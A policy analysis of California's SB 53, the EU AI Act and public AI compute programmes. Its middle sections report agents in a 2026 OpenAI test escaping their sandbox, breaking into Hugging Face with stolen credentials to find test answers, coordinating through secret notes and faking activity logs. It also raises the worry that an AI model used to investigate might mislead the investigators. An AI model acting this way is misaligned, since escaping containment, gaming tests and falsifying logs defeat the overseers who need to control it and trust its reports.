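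Spending thresholds carry a different risk, that companies will cut research to stay below them. The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act set one of its thresholds at $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months. A company that met the bill's revenue test and planned to spend $1.02 billion could have avoided the extra duties by cutting $21 million from its research. The spending test in California's November proposals would likewise give companies near the threshold a direct reason to do less research. Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by phasing in the duties over several levels of spending, so that no single project triggered all of them.

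## What frontier AI disclosure has cost and revealed

Studies of older rules are only a rough guide to frontier AI laws, but direct evidence is starting to emerge. The EU's duties on model developers have applied since August 2025, and California's SB 53 since January 2026. The figures for compliance costs are mostly forecasts, and the most alarming one concerns a different part of the EU's law. Under these laws, developers have published fuller safety documents, but California's reporting rule did not reveal the year's best-known AI accident.

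### Early estimates for the EU AI Act

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites two forecasts of what the AI Act would cost companies. A 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues put compliance at up to 17 per cent of an AI system's total cost. The other forecast put it at up to €400,000 for some types of system.

The two figures agree for a system that costs about €2.4 million but differ widely for a frontier model. For a $174 million training run, 17 per cent is about $30 million, while €400,000 is well under 1 per cent of the total. Applying the percentage to a frontier model assumes that compliance costs rise in proportion to the training budget. Testing costs may grow, since a more capable model has more dangerous abilities to test, but the time it takes to write an incident report doesn't rise in proportion to the cost of training.

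The 17 per cent figure also predates the final Act by three years. Marino and Lane illustrate the Act's demands with its rules on data governance, logging, human oversight and accuracy, which apply to high-risk uses such as hiring software. The Digital Omnibus postponed those rules until at least December 2027, so nobody can yet compare the forecast with what companies spend to meet them. The forecast is also poor evidence of what the separate duties on general-purpose models cost.

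### What a compliance team might cost

Suppose a large frontier developer employs 20 people, at $400,000 a year each, to write its framework, prepare model reports and handle incidents under the American laws. The team would cost $8 million a year, which is 1.6 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.04 per cent for one that earns $20 billion. The staffing and pay figures are assumptions, and no developer supplied them.

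| Compliance staff | Yearly cost | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2 million | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 20 | $8 million | 1.6% | 0.04% |
| 100 | $40 million | 8% | 0.2% |

Only work that a company would not have done anyway counts as a cost of the law. At least twelve developers had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025, before SB 53 took effect. If 15 of the 20 staff in the illustration would have had the same jobs without the law, it adds $2 million a year. That figure excludes outside auditors, engineers' time and any loss from revealing secrets.

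Elon Musk's xAI has made the strongest claim that disclosure would expose trade secrets. In December 2025 it sued to block AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argued that its datasets are valuable because competitors cannot see them. This harm is plausible, but it comes from disclosing data, whereas SB 53 covers safety practices. xAI made the same distinction when it signed only the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice.

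### Late launches in Europe

A delay in releasing an AI product in Europe counts against the AI Act's disclosure duties only if those duties caused it. Critics of EU regulation often point to such delays, but other EU laws can cause them. Data-protection law may hold up a product if a company wants to train on users' posts or let an assistant read their messages, and competition rules may do so if a dominant company builds an assistant into its phones and shuts out rivals.

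Dates help to separate these causes. The Act's duties on general-purpose models did not apply before August 2025, although a company that postponed a launch before then may have been preparing for them. Which product is missing also matters. If European businesses can already buy access to a model, but a phone assistant that uses it is unavailable, the duties on the model are an unlikely explanation. A company's own account is useful evidence, but the company may prefer to blame regulators for a product that is not ready.

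The disclosure duties add little waiting time by themselves. Under the EU's Code, a developer must send its safety report by the time it releases the model, and SB 53 requires a model report with each release. Neither makes the developer wait for an official to approve the report. Preparing it can still delay a launch, particularly if the tests are unfinished.

National security controls had a more direct effect in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and that the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days under an export-control directive. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. If Europeans could not use one of these models that summer, US restrictions may have been the reason, so a study that attributed every missing model to EU regulation would get the cause wrong.

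### Releases after SB 53 took effect

American developers kept releasing powerful models after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex about five weeks later. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April and released Fable 5 in June, and the two companies launched three more models between them on 22 September. The law therefore did not halt frontier development, though these releases cannot show whether it caused a smaller delay.

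The effects of SB 53 are hard to isolate, partly because chip rental prices rose sharply and the federal government began restricting models on security grounds during the same period. Developers had also known what the law would require since September 2025, so some of its effects could have come before it took effect in January.

Researchers also lack a good comparison group. SB 53 covered all the large American developers at once, and each sells much the same models in every state. Chinese developers would be a poor comparison because they face different rules and have different access to chips.

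Major model releases are also few. Five developers releasing three each in a typical year would produce 15. If releases occurred at random around that average, the yearly total would commonly vary by about four, the square root of 15. A law that slowed releases by 10 per cent would remove one or two, too few to distinguish from chance.

Changes in investment and company location are also hard to interpret. A fall in investment after January could reflect chip prices or interest rates. A company might leave California for lower taxes, and it would still have disclosure duties if it kept offering its models in New York and Illinois after those states' laws took effect.

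### Longer frameworks and weaker promises

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of AI, found that developers published more as the American and European compliance deadlines approached. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all issued fuller or updated frameworks. The timing suggests the laws had some influence, but the deadlines were too close together to tell which law mattered more.

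The institute's panel of seven experts was unimpressed by the frameworks. Some had no numerical limits, no truly independent audits, or no clear statement of who could stop a release. Anthropic's framework received the highest grade, a B-, and xAI's received a D. Mistral got an F for safety frameworks and the lowest overall score of the nine companies, although it had signed the EU's Code of Practice.

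These grades are judgments by people with views about regulation. One panel member, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which campaigned for SB 53. But readers can check the documents to confirm that the limits and audits are missing.

SB 53 allows such omissions. California Legislature staff wrote in a September 2025 analysis that the bill did not prescribe "any particular standards" for disclosures. A large developer has to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk, so it can comply even with an unimpressive answer.

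Four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) also weakened or withdrew promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. Some said their decision would depend on what competitors did. SB 53 could have added to the pressure to weaken these promises, since it made large developers' published promises legally binding. If so, companies would be committing themselves to less while publishing more text. The Future of Life Institute's findings are consistent with that explanation, but growing commercial competition would explain them equally well.

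### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework called for (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the company's first to reach the framework's "high" cybersecurity risk category. At that level, the framework called for extra safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

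OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company conceded that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

OpenAI may have been right about the model, but the Midas Project had a good point about procedure. OpenAI could have amended its framework before the release, as SB 53 allows. Instead, it used the model's safety report to interpret its own rule when the rule became inconvenient.

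In this case, publication let an outside group, The Midas Project, compare the framework with the safety report and make a specific complaint. The group could not take the complaint to court, because only the Attorney General can enforce the disclosure duties. When Nolan asked about the case, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

### An attack that the state did not have to hear about

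KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a July 2026 test in which OpenAI measured how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, and confined them to a network whose only internet access was through a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, then moved from machine to machine until they reached one with an open internet connection. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test, and broke into its systems with stolen credentials.

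Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they left secret notes for one another, and that 700 joined the attack. Yet Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

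The answer may be less certain than Snow suggested, because developers must report some deception by a model even if it hurts nobody. In late August, after the hearing, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but it is debatable whether that covers OpenAI's test, which was set up to measure hacking ability. In December, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office still considered it unclear whether developers had been required to report any of the year's incidents.

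The reporting deadline is also weak because it starts when a developer discovers an incident. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. A company that monitors its models poorly will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report.

Outsiders cannot yet tell how many incident reports California has received, because the reports are confidential and the first yearly summary is not due until January 2027. The reports may also contain little detail. The law, as posted on the legal research site Counsel Stack, requires a developer to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. Officials would have to ask for the logs and technical details needed to understand an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

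What the public did learn in 2026 came mostly through other routes:

| Event | How it became public | Role of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged breach of OpenAI's framework, February | The Midas Project compared OpenAI's documents | Made the framework binding |
| Takeover of a German website, May | Reuters linked it to OpenAI in September | Not covered, according to Mission Local |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face announced the breach, then OpenAI admitted responsibility | State said it required no report |
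| METR's findings about that attack, August | OpenAI gave investigators access voluntarily | None |

Voluntary disclosure also gives a distorted picture of the industry. KQED noted in late July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. Meta had also done so by September. The other developers may have had better security, had weaker monitoring or been less willing to disclose failures. A common reporting duty would make the companies easier to compare.

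### California sues under older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. According to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the office subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, legal grounds that are both much older than SB 53.

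According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI told the public that it tested its models under strict control, then ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A court has yet to rule on these allegations.

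If the state proves its allegations, the case will show that prosecutors can compare a company's published safety promises with its conduct to argue that it misled customers. The penalty then doesn't depend only on SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation.

But the state struggled to get information even with subpoenas. In its complaint, it accuses OpenAI of responding with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the company's spokesperson also objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory had found.

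That objection identifies a problem with relying on lawsuits, although it does not excuse the attack. OpenAI gave the state a count of its failures, and the count then appeared in a complaint against the company. Another developer might conclude that not keeping a count is safer. Clearly requiring every large developer to record and report loss of control would weaken that incentive, provided the state could catch companies that kept poor records.

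### The $400,000 investigation

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows why checking disclosures can require a lot of computing. The investigators had to examine activity from about 1,200 agents, including more than 70,000 messages. This was too much for a small team to read quickly, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. Stan reports that the work took six days instead of the planned two and used about $400,000 of model credits, which OpenAI provided free.

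This arrangement created another problem besides the financial conflict of interest. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report, called the effort a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge described the tools as "unproven and currently flawed".

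OpenAI also limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. They could therefore explain a good deal about what the agents did, but much less about whether the company was negligent.

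At the late-November price of $2.95 an hour per chip, $400,000 would rent about 940 H100 chips for six days. With that much public compute, investigators could run a model they chose themselves, such as one with downloadable weights, and would not have to trust one related to the model under investigation. They might have to accept a less capable model for reading OpenAI's logs, and they would still need the logs themselves.

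Costs would rise quickly if such inquiries became routine. Investigating 80 losses of control at $400,000 each would cost $32 million, more than twice CAISI's $15 million appropriation, though most incidents would presumably take less work to investigate than an attack by hundreds of agents. Still, a law that produces more reports without funding investigations may add little knowledge.

### Whether disclosure achieves anything

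Academic critics of relying on disclosure object more to its design than to its cost. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three gaps in laws about training data. One is between a law's purpose and the information it requires. If a developer states that its dataset contains personal information, people still cannot find out whether their own data is included unless they can search the dataset.

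There is also an enforcement gap, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a disclosure is accurate. A model can memorise a document and never reproduce it, so testing the model cannot prove that the developer listed all its training sources. The last gap is between disclosure and change, because people may not read or understand what a company publishes, and the company may carry on as before.

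SB 53 has versions of all three problems. It aims to reveal catastrophic risks early, but most of its incident categories apply only after someone has been hurt. Developers summarize the risks from their internal use of models for the state, which has little ability to check the summaries. The Midas Project found a possible broken promise in published documents, but only after GPT-5.3-Codex was on the market.

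Rishi Bommasani contributed to both this critique and the 2025 California report that recommended more transparency. The two positions are compatible because Shen and colleagues want lawmakers to decide what each disclosure is for, make it verifiable, and then require enough information to serve that purpose.

Supporters of SB 53 answer that governments have to start somewhere. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. Ziosi and colleagues' Carnegie study of SB 53 describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence while lawmakers decide what else to do.

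The Carnegie study says the law is not sufficient and that California needs stronger evaluation of models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI systems that could automate AI research. It also says that early decisions about how much detail frameworks must include and how officials sort incident reports will shape the system for years. The study thus accepts much of the critics' argument about enforcement and capable readers.

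Those readers are hard to find because few people have the expertise, and AI companies also want to hire them. Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie study and has studied how to use incident reports, has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives them. Two others who worked on the study have gone to AI companies, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic and Dean Ball to OpenAI.

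The defence of SB 53 as a source of evidence is only partly convincing after one year. Legislators learned a great deal about loss of control in 2026, but mainly from a victim, journalists, voluntary disclosures and a prosecutors' investigation. Officials may have learned more from the law's confidential reports. The law's clearest public contribution was to make frameworks binding, so a watchdog could accuse a company of breaking a legal duty instead of an informal promise.

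State senator Scott Wiener believes SB 1047, his vetoed 2024 bill, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. That is plausible, since the bill's reporting duty did not depend on injury. Nathan Calvin of Encode argues the bill's mandatory audits could have helped prevent such failures. This is harder to judge, because an auditor might have missed the same flaw in the package service that OpenAI missed. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had urged Governor Newsom to veto the bill, told Mission Local they did not regret doing so. Khanna still prefers federal regulation.

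Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill in early December to revise SB 53, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). It would lower the law's threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. It would also require developers to disclose loss-of-control incidents, which would cover the Hugging Face attack. The lower threshold alone would not have made the attack reportable, because the agents injured nobody.

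## What subsidised computing has delivered

Supporters of public compute say that universities and young companies lack the chips to test their good ideas. Surveys confirm the shortage, and a careful study of one shared computing programme found that scientists who got more machine time published more. Governments have examined their newer AI programmes less rigorously, relying heavily on user surveys and interviews.

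### How far universities are behind

The typical academic AI researcher can use four chips for days at a time, according to a survey in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, add that 85 per cent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so its sample was not random.

Published papers show a similar pattern. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language technology. Among the 2025 papers that reported the type and number of their chips, the median setup was about as powerful as four Nvidia A100s (a 2020 design), or slightly more than one H100. Only 12 per cent used nine or more chips.

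Companies have meanwhile expanded their computing much faster than any university could. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing grew from 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million two years later, far more than even the largest public programmes have.

| Public programme | H100 equivalents | Share of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US NAIRR pilot | About 3,800 | 0.2% |
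| UK, Isambard-AI | About 5,400 | 0.3% |
| India's subsidised chips | At most about 38,000 | 2% |
| South Korea's frontier project, planned | About 40,000 | 2% |
| Seven EU gigafactories at opening, planned | 220,000 | 13% |

NSF (2026) put its advanced computing office's funding at $249 million in fiscal 2025, not counting its largest new facility. OpenAI has committed roughly $50 billion to computing in 2026, about 200 times as much.

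More computing power does not necessarily produce better research. Chen and colleagues found that the fifth of papers with the most computing power had 84 to 90 per cent of the total but only 27 to 32 per cent of the citations. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation ranking. Computing power seems to matter more for large general-purpose models, where *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) links it to publication at top conferences. Both results are correlations, and well-equipped groups may also attract stronger researchers.

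### The NAIRR pilot

NAIRR, NSF's shared computing programme, began as a pilot in January 2024. NSF lists 14 federal agencies and 28 companies and non-profits as partners. The pilot mostly gave researchers access to existing machines and to services that partners contributed, so a single budget figure would not show its cost. In its first two and a half years, it supported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states.

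Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* puts the pilot's total capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS (3.77×10^18 operations a second), equivalent to roughly 3,800 H100s. At 40 per cent efficiency, that many chips would take about two years to perform 10^26 operations. An equal split among 900 teams would give each team about four chips, as many as the typical academic already had. However, teams did not all compute at once, and some needed far more than others.

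CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis from a Georgetown University research centre, attributes 87.5 per cent of the pilot's computing capacity to Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that opened in 2018. The laboratory retired Summit in November 2024, less than a year after the pilot began.

The project count shows that researchers wanted the computing, but it does not show how many applicants the pilot turned away, how much computing time the successful ones received, or how many projects were safety research. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reported that the first projects included research on language model safety, agricultural pests and aquatic science. Inside Higher Ed reported that the pilot gave priority to "societal challenges" in fields such as farming and health care.

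NSF planned to evaluate the pilot in 2026 using interviews, documents and descriptive methods. It would examine either lessons for a larger programme or early breakthroughs, in one priority area. Such an evaluation can identify good projects but cannot show whether researchers would have done them without the pilot.

In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. NSF says the centre will run the portal, coordinate suppliers and train users. The pilot had lacked this kind of support, but the award does not buy a large new cluster. In August NSF also announced a separate $100 million programme to fund state and regional AI computing hubs.

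### What British users reported

Britain has published a fuller evaluation of the AIRR, its group of public supercomputers. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that 43 universities ran 414 projects on the machines. About two-fifths of all users said access had led to new innovations, products or services, and the vast majority thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access. The consultants, London Economics, called the speed of construction "remarkable".

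These answers come from people who received free computing and may want more. A companion report estimates that British public spending on AI computing returns £6 for every £1. That figure would be too high if it counted work that users would otherwise have done on rented chips.

Measures of unmet need are also unreliable. Salmon cites a study in which the consultancy Technopolis estimated that current demand is 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and that national programmes meet around 15 per cent of Britain's demand for advanced computing. Fifteen per cent of the lower figure is about 5 billion hours, but Isambard-AI, the largest AIRR machine, can supply at most 48 million hours a year, so the estimates of total demand and of the share met can hardly measure the same thing. Technopolis warned that its survey probably over-represented people who already used national facilities.

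### Evidence that access raises output

To find out what shared computing achieves, researchers have to compare similar projects that received different amounts of it. Boudou and McKeon (*Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, 2024) could make this comparison for XSEDE, an NSF programme that shared supercomputers among American scientists until 2022. A committee first judged how much computing each project needed, without knowing how much was available. XSEDE then reduced the awards by a formula, because demand always exceeded supply.

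If the committee decided that two projects each needed 10 million hours, one that applied in a quiet quarter might get all of them, while one that applied in a busy quarter might get 7 million. The difference would come from the number of other applicants, not from the quality of either project. Boudou and McKeon also adjusted for the share of each project's funding from NSF, because the formula favoured NSF-funded work.

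A study of 711 projects found that giving a project an extra 10 percentage points of the computing it needed led to about 15 per cent more papers, or roughly one more than the average of 6.4. Researchers with more computing also chose newer and less popular topics. The quality of the journals did not change, and average citations did not rise significantly.

This is good evidence that rationing holds scientists back, but it is a limited guide to AI subsidies. Most XSEDE users worked at universities, often on simulations in fields such as materials science and biophysics. The sample also leaves out projects with no identifiable papers. Because total supply was fixed, more computing for one project meant less for another, so the study does not directly measure the return on buying another machine.

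In *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026) studied a larger change, the arrival of the first computers at 184 American universities between 1950 and 1970. Within each university, they compared subjects that had relied heavily on calculation with those that had not. After a computer arrived, calculation-heavy physical sciences gained 15 per cent in publications and 22 per cent in citations relative to the others. In the social sciences, the gains were 10 and 32 per cent.

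Most of those computers were in shared centres, much like today's public clusters. But getting a first computer is a bigger change than going from four AI chips to 40. Papers that used computers were no more likely than others to be cited in patents, which gives less reason to expect quick commercial benefits.

Studies of research grants suggest that subsidies achieve most when the recipient has no other source of money. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) compared scientists just above and below the cut-off for grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Winning a grant produced only about one extra paper over five years, an increase of 7 per cent. Boudou and McKeon note that this small effect is consistent with unsuccessful applicants finding other funding.

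Sabrina Howell (2017) made a similar comparison of small firms that applied for research grants from the US Energy Department. An early-stage award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital and increased its patenting and revenue. The effects were stronger for firms that were short of money. On this evidence, free chips should do more for a university group with no cloud budget than for a start-up whose investors would have paid for them.

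### Machines that age and money that flows to suppliers

Public supercomputers fall quickly in the world rankings. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th and Cambridge's Dawn from 92nd to 117th. If a government spends years approving a cluster, it may already be behind newer machines when it opens.

But old chips can still be useful. From 2023 onwards, A100s were the most common chips in the papers that Chen and colleagues studied, even after the H100 arrived. Australian universities also rely mainly on A100s and still use the older V100s, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). Ageing chips are a much bigger problem for a government that wants to train a frontier model than for one that wants to support ordinary research.

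Critics also object that subsidy money ends up with chip makers and cloud companies. The five largest owners have increased their share of the world's AI computing power from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent, according to Epoch AI. If chips are scarce, a large enough subsidy raises their price as well as the number researchers can use.

Current research programmes are too small to do that. Epoch AI says capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, about 4,000 times the NSF office's funding. Public ownership can also reduce dependence on cloud companies, though not on chip makers. KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* reports that the state's community colleges want $21 million for their own AI network. Their funding request forecasts that it would cost much less than commercial services, but the saving is not yet proven.

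### Who gets the computing time

Public allocation tends to favour institutions that are already strong. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71 per cent of users of NSF's shared machines and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. They point out that poorer universities lack the staff and time to apply. Politicians may instead spread chips across so many regions that nobody has enough to run a large experiment.

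Officials cannot settle who should get subsidised computing by promising fairness. *FAIR-Compute* (2026), a study of shared research computing, found that people took "fair" to mean different things: scientific merit, equal access, national priorities or a return proportional to each funder's contribution. It also found that manual peer review, not hardware, was the main obstacle to expansion. Small awards with quick checks would help new applicants. For larger awards, XSEDE's method of separating expert judgment from a published formula leaves less room for favouritism, although someone still has to choose the formula.

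More computing may not help a group that lacks people who can use it. In an older CSET survey, AI researchers named talent as a limiting factor more often than computing. Training people costs far less than buying chips, so a programme that neglects training may waste much of its hardware budget.

### Could subsidies speed up a race?

People who want AI development to slow down have reason to worry about any policy that makes computing cheaper. The NAIRR pilot's machines were too weak to add much directly to competition between frontier developers. But the XSEDE study found that researchers with more computing explore newer topics. Companies can then use whatever those researchers publish. The worry applies more directly to South Korea's frontier project, which is meant to compete with leading foreign models.

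Governments can reduce the risk of speeding up a race by specifying what subsidised computing is for. Computing time reserved for testing models or improving safeguards is less likely to speed up a race than time for training a larger model, although some safety research also makes models more useful. A small programme that avoids racing cannot also give the public its own frontier model, though supporters sometimes promise both.

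### Testing what companies disclose

Industry teams run most of the largest AI experiments, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024). Outsiders who cannot repeat those experiments have to rely on what companies tell them. Public compute can let outsiders check companies' claims about openly available models themselves, and this does not require a huge cluster.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes for each of its 405 billion weights. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a researcher needs at least 11 chips to load the model, and in practice 16, because servers usually contain eight. A typical academic with four chips would have to compress the weights to about a quarter of their size, which could change the behaviour being tested. A small AIRR project's allowance of 10,000 chip-hours would run 16 chips for 26 days.

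The National Deep Inference Fabric, an NSF-funded project led by Northeastern University, runs large open models on a public supercomputer in Illinois and lets researchers elsewhere examine and alter the models' internal calculations. Researchers can use it to study how a model reaches an answer, which they could not learn from a company's safety report.

Researchers still cannot access closed models without developers' cooperation. American economists faced a similar barrier with confidential census records, and the government built secure centres where approved researchers could use them. Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023), in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, found that as these centres spread, nearby researchers, including some who did not use the data, published more policy-relevant work in leading journals. A secure centre for AI could hold model weights or incident logs alongside public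 chips, but a government would first have to obtain the weights or logs, whereas the Census Bureau already had the records it shared.
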